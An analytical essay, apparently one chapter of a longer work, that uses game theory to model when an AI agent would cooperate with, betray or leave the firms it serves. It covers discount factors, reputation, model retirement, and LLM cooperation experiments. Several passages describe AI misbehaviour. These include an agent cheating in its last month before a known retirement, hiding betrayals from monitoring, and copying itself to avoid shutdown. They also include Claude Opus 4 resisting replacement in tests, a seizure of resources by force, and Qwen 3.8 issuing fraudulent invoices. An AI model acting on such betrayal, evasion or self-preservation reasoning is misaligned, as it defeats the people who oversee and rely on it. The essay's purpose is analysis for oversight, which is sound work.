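Some human skills may keep their value longer than others. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a human can earn more than an AI that is far better in every field of work, if the human is better at coordinating others and this advantage is valuable enough. In one plotted example, the wages of both productive human workers and human coordinators fall as AI competence triples. The productive workers lose their jobs, while the coordinators move into teams of AI workers and still earn more than they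 could elsewhere. An agent that relies on people for coordination may therefore have a reason to stay after it no longer needs their other work.

### When computing can replace every worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages in the long run if AI can do every kind of valuable work and the supply of computing grows without limit. Under these assumptions, it is worth using computing for every task that growth depends on, even if some people continue to do the same work. If humans alone did one of these tasks, such as producing energy, its output would stay fixed and limit the growth of the whole economy. Comparative advantage therefore does not imply that AI should leave any of these tasks entirely to humans.

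The cost of computing then sets human wages. If doing a worker's job takes 5 units of computing, the worker earns the price of 5 units, because that is what employers save by hiring a human. Some less essential work, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, may remain entirely human, but its wages can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace it. Once AI can do the last task that required a scarce skill, the wage for that skill can drop suddenly to this level.

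An AI employer gains nothing from hiring humans if their wage equals the cost of replacing them. In the warehouse example, the agent gained 5 per period because staff who saved it 8 accepted 3. If other employers competed for the same staff, they would bid the pay up toward 8, and at that wage the agent would be no worse off without them. In Restrepo's model, when all work is essential and AI can do all of it, output would fall by exactly what human workers had been paid if they all left. Humans would still earn wages, but their labor would give an AI no reason to stay. The result assumes competitive markets, so an agent that can hire workers for less than other employers can would still lose that saving if it left.

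Restrepo's model also implies a different answer from Smith's to the common objection that computing will become too cheap for opportunity costs to matter. Smith replies that abundant AI will make society richer, which will increase demand for AI's best uses and keep raising its opportunity cost. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing instead settles at a constant level, and so do wages. When he allows AI to do scientific research too, advancing technology keeps raising the value of both computing and human work. Even then, labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero, because the supply of computing grows faster than the supply of people.

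Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, and that they might one day reach 10⁵⁴. At that point, 8 billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. But by these estimates, today's computers have less than a ten-thousandth of the combined capacity of human brains, so the limit could be a long way off unless AI can do human jobs with far less computing than a brain uses.

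Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. If total wages were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a separate economy without AI and producing as they used to. The proof fails if production also needs other scarce resources, such as land or energy, because the separate economy would have to compete with AI for them. The comparative-advantage argument has the same weakness, as the energy exception shows.

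An AI might have a reason to stay on peaceful terms with humans even if their work were worthless to it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems that own property would benefit from keeping everyone's property secure. If they took the property of humans who no longer produced anything, they would set a precedent that could be used against them, since each could expect newer systems to make it obsolete too. The host, Daniel Filan, objects that they could protect everyone who still does useful work and exclude only those who produce nothing. Assadi answers that even AIs doing useful work would fear becoming unproductive later. That fear would be weaker in an AI that expected its owners to keep upgrading it, and Filan thinks AIs may well be easier to upgrade than humans.

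### The value of a good reputation

Reputation can also give an agent a reason to treat the firms well when it no longer needs their labor. A good reputation is worth the present value of the extra income it brings. Suppose other customers would pay the logistics agent 9 per period if it had a clean record, but only 8 if they knew it had betrayed the firms. With δ = 0.8, losing 1 in every later period costs the agent 4 in present value.

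Having a reputation to protect changes the agent's decision when its outside option is 9. Without one, it would betray the firms, because the immediate gain of 6 outweighs a later loss worth 4. Damage to its reputation would raise that loss to 8. This is more than the gain, so the agent cooperates.

Reputation does less to prevent an open departure, because an agent that gives notice and finishes its work leaves with a clean record and can collect the full 9 elsewhere. If new customers offered 11, it would leave the firms, but concern for its reputation would still discourage it from cheating them before it left.

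For reputation to have this effect, other potential customers must find out how the agent behaved. If only half of them learned of the betrayal, the agent's loss of reputation would halve to 2, and its total loss of 6 would just equal its gain. Customers must also care about what they learn, and one with no other way to get the work done may hire a known cheat. Finally, they must be able to recognize the agent as the one that cheated before.

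*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital that attracts future business. An agent's reputation depends on how good its ratings are and how long its record is, since a high score from three customers is weaker evidence than the same score from three thousand. At each point, the agent can work honestly, or it can exploit its reputation by cheating and then start again from a worse position. How much it loses by starting again depends on how quickly it can win back business and on any direct cost of restarting.

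If the logistics agent could take a new name after cheating, its loss would depend on how customers treat newcomers. Suppose they pay a newcomer 8, the same as a known cheat, but trust it after three periods without trouble. The reputation loss is then 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95. The total loss is 5.95, slightly less than the gain of 6, so the agent would cheat. If customers took four periods to trust a newcomer, the total loss would be 6.36 and the agent would cooperate. Slower trust makes cheating less attractive, but honest newcomers have to accept worse terms for longer.

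A platform can make new identities hard to get by checking who is behind each account. Gatta and colleagues contrast such platforms with blockchain systems, where anyone can create an identity without permission. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, records AI agents' identities and reputations in public registries. Anyone can read an agent's record, but the agent or its owner may be able to abandon that identity with little loss after a betrayal.

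### Copies and retraining

A lasting name is easier to define for a company than for an AI agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI asks the user about unauthorized access to a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible.

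Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean tying an AI's actions to a responsible human, and "thick identity" to mean picking out a particular AI system with stable goals of its own. Thin identity lets customers blame the owner. To deter the AI itself, a penalty must set back that AI's goals, and a bad rating won't do that if it is given to the wrong agent.

Running many copies of an agent can make its reputation more valuable or nearly worthless. Suppose ten copies of the logistics agent work under one name for separate groups of firms, and each earns 1 extra per period because customers trust that name. A betrayal by one copy would bring in 6 and cost the ten copies 40 in lost reputation. If the copies share goals, they have a strong reason to keep one another honest. If each copy cares only about its own income, a copy that cheats counts only its own loss of 4, so it still gains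 by cheating. And if customers rate every copy separately, an owner can let one copy cheat, shut it down and give its work to another with a clean record.

Retraining weakens reputation because a record describes how an earlier version behaved. In Affonso's tests, cooperation differed greatly between models from the same company, so customers have good reason to trust a record less after an upgrade, which leaves the agent with less to protect. If there is a 25 percent chance in each period that retraining will make its record irrelevant, the weight the agent gives to next period's reputation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and an extra 1 per period is worth 1.5 instead of 4. In the example with an outside option of 9, the total loss from betrayal falls to 5.5, so the agent cheats. The retrained agent may also have different goals, in which case the present one has little reason to preserve a good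 name for it.

### More customers or fewer partners

As an agent becomes more capable, it can take on more work, so it stands to lose more future income if it loses its reputation. But its customers will also trust it with more, so it can take more in a single betrayal. Gatta and colleagues model both effects. If the logistics agent handled twice as much business and every payoff doubled, it would gain 12 and lose 16 by betraying a customer, the same ratio as before. Reputation deters betrayal more strongly if the extra work is spread across many customers, so that the agent can cheat only a few of them before the rest find out, and less strongly if a single customer hands over much more at once.

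A more capable agent may also need fewer partners. If it can build its own warehouses and write its own software, it has less need for the trust of people who supply them. In the example, once a good reputation is worth less than 0.5 per period, it no longer prevents betrayal when the outside option is 9. The agent may still care what other AI agents think of it, but that protects the firms only if those agents object to mistreating humans.

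## How much weight an agent gives to the future

A good reputation, like most reasons to stay, brings its benefits later, so it deters betrayal only if the agent's discount factor, δ, is high enough. An AI agent's δ depends on how impatient it is, on the chance that somebody will replace it, retrain it or shut it down, on how much it values payoffs to later versions of itself, and on how long the firms take to notice a betrayal and respond.

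### Slow detection and short lives

Suppose the logistics agent isn't impatient, but each day there is a 1 in 182 chance that its owner will shut it down. On average, it will run for 182 days. Let a period be the time between a betrayal and the firms' response, so that δ is the chance the agent is still running when they respond. If they respond within a day, δ is 1 − 1/182, or 0.99. If they take 30 days, it is (1 − 1/182)³⁰, or 0.85. The last column of the table applies the earlier limit, v ≤ 16 − 6/δ.

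| Time until the firms respond | δ | Highest v at which the agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.99 | 9.97 |
| 30 days | 0.85 | 8.9 |
| 90 days | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 365 days | 0.13 | none |

At v = 9 the agent needs a δ of 0.86, so the firms would have to respond in just under 28 days, and a 30-day response would be slightly too late. They would have about 93 days at v = 6 and about 154 at v = 2. These figures assume that payoffs grow in proportion to the length of the period, so an agent that cheats unnoticed for 90 days gains three times as much as one that cheats for 30.

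δ depends mainly on the firms' response time as a share of the agent's expected life. If the agent ran for twice as long but the firms also took twice as long to catch it, δ would stay almost the same.

The risk of shutdown lowers δ in this way only if it doesn't depend on what the agent does. Using shutdown as a punishment makes cooperation easier. If the firms could be sure of shutting the agent down once they discovered a betrayal, the agent would lose all its later income instead of falling back on v, so it would cooperate at any δ of at least 0.375.

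Leaving may also change the risk of shutdown. Suppose the agent has a δ of 0.85 while it works for the firms, but 0.95 after it leaves, because its owner can no longer replace it. Staying is worth 10/(1 − 0.85), or about 67. Leaving openly for an outside option of 6 is worth 6/(1 − 0.95), or 120, so the agent leaves even though it earns less per period. With these figures, leaving is better when v exceeds about 3.3. The participation constraint reduces to 10 ≥ v only if the agent is equally safe whether it stays or leaves.

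### Impatience

Researchers have tried to measure how impatient language models are by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) estimated discount rates below 0.005 for models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates, as is usual for the questionnaire it used, $100 due in 30 days is worth at least $87 now to a model and about $72 to a person.

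These answers are weak evidence of how patient an agent would be at work. In the same study, writing out its reasoning made one small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't fit any normal pattern of discounting, in which a chooser becomes steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows. A chatbot quoted in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) said it had estimated how impatient people usually are and answered accordingly. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but imitating people would explain why the answers are so unstable.

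Patience also does little good if an agent can't tell which payoffs will arrive in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with deadlines that only the smaller sum would arrive in time to meet. The small Qwen model at the center of the study chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, consistently chose well.

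Developers may be able to set a model's patience directly. Adding a signal to a Qwen model's internal activity raised the odds that it would prefer a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, but stronger signals made its writing worse.

### How long developers keep their models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for Claude models. Eight of the models that Anthropic has retired or scheduled for retirement have a date in their name, and their retirement dates fall 12 to 25 months after it. An agent that expected to run for 400 days, about 13 months, would have a δ of 0.93 if the firms took 30 days to respond, which is high enough at v = 9.

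But customers may replace an agent long before its developer retires the underlying model. The earliest possible retirement dates for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are 84 and 69 days apart. If the releases were similarly spaced, a firm that always switched to the newest version would keep each one for about 77 days. With an expected life of 77 days and a 30-day response, δ is only 0.68.

Advance notice of retirement creates a different problem. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. If the logistics agent learned its own retirement date and knew that the firms took 30 days to detect cheating, it would have nothing to lose by cheating in its last 30 days. The date would create a known final round, and cooperation could then break down in earlier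 rounds too. The firms could reduce the damage by removing the agent's control over valuable stock and payments before that last month.

Retirement can also erase a customer's changes to a model. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), the models OpenAI scheduled for shutdown that day included versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes). If the logistics agent were one of these, the firms would have to train a replacement, which might not have the same goals.

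Anthropic has promised to keep retired models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers all publicly released models and those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In November 2025, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies. Anthropic also interviews models about their preferences before retiring them, but doesn't promise to act on the answers.

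An agent gets no payoff while its weights are in storage, so the promise to preserve them raises δ only if the agent expects to be run again or values its own preservation. There is one precedent for continued use: Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

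### Whether the agent's goals outlast it

Replacement matters less to an agent that values its successor's payoffs. Suppose the logistics agent values them half as much as its own, and the successor takes over its work for the firms. The agent then loses half the value of its future when it is replaced, instead of all of it, which has the same effect on δ as halving the daily chance of shutdown. It acts as if it expected to run for 364 days. With a 30-day response, its δ rises from 0.85 to 0.92, and it cooperates at v = 9. If it valued its successor's payoffs as much as its own, replacement wouldn't lower δ.

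There is some evidence that models distinguish between successors in this way. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if the new model didn't share its values. It preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, its aversion to shutdown led it to misbehave.

*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an essay that argues against how AI companies retire models, describes data showing that newer Claude models object less to retirement than older ones. This could help or hurt cooperation, depending on why they accept it. A model might accept retirement because it cares about what its successors achieve, which means it has a high discount factor δ, or because it cares little about anything that happens later, which means its δ is low. The threat of losing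 future business would hardly affect a model with a low δ.

### How capability changes the weight on the future

The leading models handle deadlines better than weaker models do, which suggests that more capable agents will probably plan further ahead. That should help sustain cooperation, because in Kang's simulations cooperation generally failed when agents considered only the next move.

A more capable agent may also hide a betrayal for longer, which lowers δ. If it could delay the firms' response from 30 days to 90, its δ would fall from 0.85 to 0.61. Better monitoring, perhaps by other AI systems, could shorten the delay again.

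As AI agents become more capable, an agent's expected life could get longer or shorter. Rapid progress gives owners a reason to upgrade often, but they may see less need to replace an agent that already does everything they want. An agent that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down. That might raise δ, the weight it gives to future payoffs, more outside the arrangement than inside it, making departure more attractive. A more patient agent is also not safer in every way, because patience makes it more tempting for each side to restrict the other early.

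### Do AI systems respond to the chance of another round?

Experimenters have mostly changed δ by varying the chance that a game will continue. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten standard strategies, such as grim trigger. They told the models in the prompts how likely the match was to end after each round. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the more successful players gained copies at the expense of the others. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

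| Chance of another round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini and GPT-4o mini behaved alike in longer games but responded in opposite ways when games became shorter. In the tournament where the chance of another round fell below the 50 percent threshold for these payoffs, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. By the end, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini had none. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the models.

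*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded little to the chance of another round. In its own experiment, 234 people played repeated dilemmas with an 80 percent chance of another round, most of them against GPT-5.2. The payoffs can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least 35 percent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90 percent of its games, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. The experiment used only one continuation chance, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have defected in shorter games.

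The people in that experiment cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they couldn't communicate with the model, and in 84 percent when they could chat with it before each game. They kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. If the logistics firms carried out their threats as rarely, their agent would have less to lose by betraying them than the thresholds imply.

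Algorithms that learn by trial and error respond more systematically to the discount factor δ. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Q-learning programs, which gradually come to favor actions that have led to higher long-run payoffs, with pairs of people. Both played twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which combined four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95 with three rewards for mutual cooperation. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The programs never cooperated when both the discount factor and the reward were low, though people sometimes did. When both were very high, programs set to experiment more cooperated more than people.

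The programs also punished defection differently from people, who often used tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, or the grim trigger, which defects forever once the other player defects. The logistics firms' threat resembles the grim trigger, but the programs hardly ever learned that strategy when the same two played together throughout training. Some learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so they alternated endlessly between cooperating and defecting. When the programs trained with changing partners in larger groups, this cycle disappeared and the grim trigger became common.

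In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that an algorithm may need more patience to cooperate than the basic threshold implies. They trained a program to earn as much as possible against imitations of human players. With their payoffs, cooperation is possible when δ is at least 0.375, but the program began by cooperating only at 0.85 and defected at 0.55 and 0.40. Its choices matched a stricter threshold of 0.583, which accounts for the risk of cooperating while the other player defects. People followed this threshold much more loosely.

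To apply the same rule to the logistics agent, suppose that it gets 0 in any period when it does its work but the firms withhold payment, and that the firms' payoffs mirror its own. The minimum δ is then (6 + v)/16, where 6 is the agent's gain from cheating and v is its loss if the firms cheat. This raises the minimum from 0.43 to 0.50 at v = 2, from 0.60 to 0.75 at v = 6, and from 0.86 to 0.94 at v = 9. For an agent that expects to run for 182 days, the longest safe response time at v = 9 falls from about 28 days to less than 12.

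### Stronger models and ways to restore cooperation

Earlier studies found that models trained to reason cooperated less than others. *CoopEval* tested six models in four kinds of dilemma and found that the recent ones almost always defected when a game was played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Theory predicts defection in these one-shot games, so the result is weak evidence about how a strong model would behave in a lasting arrangement.

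The researchers then added arrangements that can, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. On their scale, 0 percent is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 percent is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single game | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, whose recent moves are visible | 32% |
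| Changing partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's moves | 80% |

Contracts did best, but the experiment enforced them automatically, and an AI agent and its partners may have nobody to enforce theirs. The 59 percent for repeated games is a better guide to self-enforcing agreements. It rose to 99 percent when the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned most became more common. Selecting models for their own earnings can therefore favor cooperation when the same partners keep meeting. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in single games, earned the least in repeated ones.

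The low scores with changing partners suggest that reputation may not sustain cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last game than with one that had no record. An agent whose customers behaved this way would have little reason to maintain a reputation for cooperating.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 percent made no clear difference to cooperation in *CoopEval*. Cooperation requires only a 50 percent chance with the payoffs used there, and all the values tested were above that, so the models may still respond to larger changes. But a high chance of continuing isn't always enough to sustain cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that longer records of past play eroded cooperation in seven models, even though they were told that each game had a 99 percent chance of going on for another round.

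Newer models do not generally cooperate less than older ones. In Affonso's tests, OpenAI's models became less cooperative, but cooperation among Google's rose from 8 to 57 percent. A developer's training choices therefore seem to matter more than capability alone.

### Points in a game and real stakes

The models in these experiments had no evident use for the points they earned. *CoopEval* told each model to maximize its own total, and the models most often justified their choices by self-interest and by how the other players would respond. This shows that current models can often work out when cooperation is to their advantage, but not how they would act if money or computing time served a goal they already had.

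A different instruction can change the result completely. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Claude 4.6 produced strategies that cooperated with each other 99 percent of the time when it was asked to be cooperative, and never when it was asked to be aggressive. The effect of an instruction also depends on the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41 percent of the time. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks on this kind of sensitivity, and its own study varied the wording of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma while keeping the payoffs fixed.

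The games also leave out most of what determines a working agent's δ. Experimenters usually state the chance of another round, whereas the logistics agent would have to estimate how long it will run. Players normally see a defection as soon as the round ends, but a defection in a real arrangement might stay hidden for months. Nobody retrains or deletes a model because of a game, though a working agent could face either.

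The firms can tell from their records how often they replace agents. They could also plant false invoices or missing stock in their accounts and time how long their checks take to find them. If the agent expects to run for 182 days and v is 9, an average detection time of 40 days would be a reason to improve the checks or give the agent less to steal, however cooperative its model had been in published tests.

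### Games in which players can leave

The option to leave can help cooperation when players use it against defectors. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) simulated groups of three who could contribute to a shared fund, take from it without contributing (defect), or sit out a round for a safe payoff. That payoff was higher than players got if everyone defected but lower than if everyone cooperated. Players copied strategies that did well, and cooperation rose to about 94 percent, but it stayed low when everyone had to take part. The most successful strategies responded to defection with a mixture of sitting out and defecting, then returned to cooperation.

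Sitting out was temporary in that model, but in *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), players could leave a partner for good and find a new one. Twenty Q-learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. After every round, either partner could end the pairing, and both then got new partners at random. Agents knew nothing about a new partner's past, so a cheat couldn't get a bad reputation.

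The agents learned to defect in the first round with any new partner, stay with that partner anyway, and cooperate from the second round on. After the first round, they mostly left partners who defected. When the experimenters matched agents at random every round, the agents soon learned to always defect.

The bad first round discourages cheating because an agent whose partner leaves has to go through another one. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner then leaves, the agent gets 1 instead of 3 in its first round with someone new, a loss of 2. The gain and loss cancel out only because the agents in this experiment gave future rounds full weight. With any discounting, the later loss would count for less than 2, and one bad round would no longer be enough to offset the gain.

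Longer probation could make up for less patience. At δ = 0.9, a cheat would lose 3.4 from two bad rounds with each new partner, more than the 2 it gains. At δ = 0.6, deterring it would take three bad rounds. At 0.5 or below, no probation would be long enough, because a cheat would lose no more than it had gained even if the bad rounds never ended. Customers who wanted to deter a short-lived AI agent from cheating one firm and moving to the next would therefore need more than a trial period.

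## What an agent could get by leaving

So far we have treated the outside option, v, as a given number. Its size depends on what the agent could take with it and what it could do alone. An agent can leave openly with what it owns, take things that belong to others and then leave, or overturn the arrangement by force.

### Three ways to leave

An agent that leaves openly earns v in every period from then on. With δ = 0.8, that adds up to 10 when v is 2 and 30 when v is 6, compared with 50 for staying. To earn v, the agent needs computers to run on, and either new customers or work it can do for itself. It also needs permission, because the computers and accounts it uses normally belong to its operator, the company or person that runs it. If the operator decides whom the agent works for, the firms should estimate the operator's outside option too.

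To gain by taking something, an agent needs access to valuable property and enough time to use it before anyone can block the agent. In the no-betrayal constraint, the 16 from betrayal is a one-time payoff, but some stolen property keeps producing income. At v = 6, betrayal is worth 16 + 24 = 40, so the agent stays. If it could also copy the firms' customer records and use them to raise its outside income to 9, betrayal would be worth 16 + 36 = 52, and it would leave. If the firms could then recover half of the 16, the total would fall to 44 and the agent would stay.

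The agent could take everything the arrangement uses by force, but it would lose the humans' help. In Mohseni's model, an AI in that position produces only a share θ of its full output, minus its losses from the conflict. Suppose the agent and the firms together produce 20 per period, of which the agent gets 10. If victory were certain and the conflict caused no losses, force would give the agent 8 per period at θ = 0.4, less than it gets by cooperating, and 12 at θ = 0.6. If the agent also lost 4 per period to the conflict, θ would have to exceed 0.7 for force to be better than cooperating. If it had only an even chance of winning and got nothing when it lost, force would give it at most 10 on average, even at θ = 1. A single logistics agent would also have to defeat the police and its own developer, so force is a more realistic concern with large groups of AI systems.

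### What an independent agent needs

An agent that wanted to live without its operator would need at least six things. The table shows who usually controls them today.

| Input | What the agent needs it for | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running its weights and storing its memory | The developer, operator or a cloud company |
| Energy | Powering and cooling the computers | Utilities and data-center owners |
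| Money | Buying computing, tools and labor | The operator, even if the agent can spend it |
| Maintenance | Recovering from failures and replacing parts | The operator's and data center's staff |
| Legal standing | Opening accounts and signing leases | The operator, because the agent has none |
| Partners | Selling its work and buying what it lacks | The operator, or the agent if partners know it by name |

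Any running copy of the agent has its skills, and the agent may also have a reputation of its own. Nearly everything else it would rely on after leaving belongs to someone who could withdraw it.

This is why independence affects the outside option more than raw capability does. In Mohseni's model, an AI working alone produces its capability times its share of resources times θ. Suppose the logistics agent could produce 20 with all the arrangement's resources and full human help. If it left with half of the resources and θ were 0.2, it would produce 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2, which is its starting outside option, v. Doubling its capability would double both v and the payoff from staying. Raising θ to 0.8 instead would raise v to 8 and leave the payoff from staying at 10. An agent with no resources would produce nothing alone, however capable it was.

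Few agents would have to survive on their own, since they could work for other people. For the logistics agent, v is the larger of what it could produce by itself and what it could earn from other customers after costs. An agent may therefore need humans to survive but not need these particular firms.

### Agents that hold money and run businesses

Several experimenters have given AI agents money and left them to earn more. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran an existing iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had an unlocked computer, $250 in a checking account and a $100 payment card. It gained five users but earned no new revenue, and its balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

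The company then repeated the experiment with seven leading models (Bottleneck Labs, *7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none made any. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 of computing. Computing alone averaged $400 per model, which the starting $300 would not have covered. Almost all the models chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours straight.

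Newer models have done better but still lost money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, so they made about 23 cents in sales for every dollar spent, excluding computing costs.

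| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, though it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 was better at finding customers, mostly for building-permit reports and funeral programs, but its advertising cost more than it brought in. The trial lasted just over three days, which is too short to tell much about whether any of the businesses would eventually have become profitable.

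These agents had only limited control over their money. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts and debit cards, and GPT-6.2 Astra still asked for human help 21 times. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. When some sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to invent one, while Gemini 4 Neon invented one twice. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a small public experiment, the experimenter also had to set up the accounts because an AI can't legally do it. An agent that earned a profit under such arrangements could still lose all of it if the account holder closed the account.

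An agent needs less to get money dishonestly than to earn it. In the seven-model trial, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, after email providers blocked its messages. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and nobody seems to have paid, but the episode shows that an agent with no honest income can still attempt large-scale fraud. The firms should therefore estimate what their agent could take dishonestly separately from what it could earn.

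### Falling running costs

An agent that paid its own running costs would benefit from the rapid fall in the cost of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents.

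The decline is fastest, at 66 percent a quarter, just after a model first reaches a level of performance, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Estimates also vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on a harder one.

Suppose the logistics agent could sell its work elsewhere for 8 per period but would have to pay 6 for computing, so its outside option, v, is 2. If the computing cost fell 13-fold, to about 0.5, v would rise to about 7.5, even though the agent had learned nothing new. The minimum δ for cooperation would rise from 0.43 to 0.71. A second 13-fold fall would have little effect, because only about 0.5 of cost would be left to save.

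Competitors' costs would also fall, so customers would pay less. If the price of the agent's work dropped from 8 to 3, v would rise only to about 2.5. Lower running costs improve an agent's outside option most when few others can do the same work.

Cheaper AI also makes it easier for an agent to run on hardware outside large data centers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. Anyone can run an open model, because its developer has published the weights. An agent built on a closed model, such as Claude, could not lawfully take its weights with it.

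The same trend could make an agent obsolete soon after it left, because its customers might be able to run something as good on a home computer within about a year. If v is 9 and δ is 0.8, betrayal would be worth 52 if the outside income lasted, compared with 50 for staying. If that income shrank by 10 percent each period after the first, betrayal would be worth only about 42. Access to upgrades can therefore be a strong reason to stay.

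### Dependence on people and physical supply chains

Even with better software, an agent still depends on the people who make and maintain physical things. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand for them exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An agent might be able to rent enough computing to run a copy of itself, but it would struggle to finance the training of a successor.

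Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of physical shops, with humans doing the manual work. In Stockholm, a Gemini-based agent arranged a café's electricity, internet, permits and job advertisements. In its first weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Its backers hoped that setup costs explained the loss, but the agent also made mistakes. It forgot earlier orders when they no longer fit in its working memory, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few staff.

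The company's San Francisco store is similar. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report that its funds had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. The founders signed the lease. The AI chose the staff, but Andon Labs legally employs them (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). If the AI left, it would have neither the premises nor the employment contracts.

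Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that AI could already run a vending-machine business and might run a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. The article attributes the longer timelines to regulation and unpredictable physical conditions, not to a lack of intelligence. These are guesses by someone who sells such systems, but they fit the evidence from the shops, where the agents could place orders but still needed people to serve the coffee.

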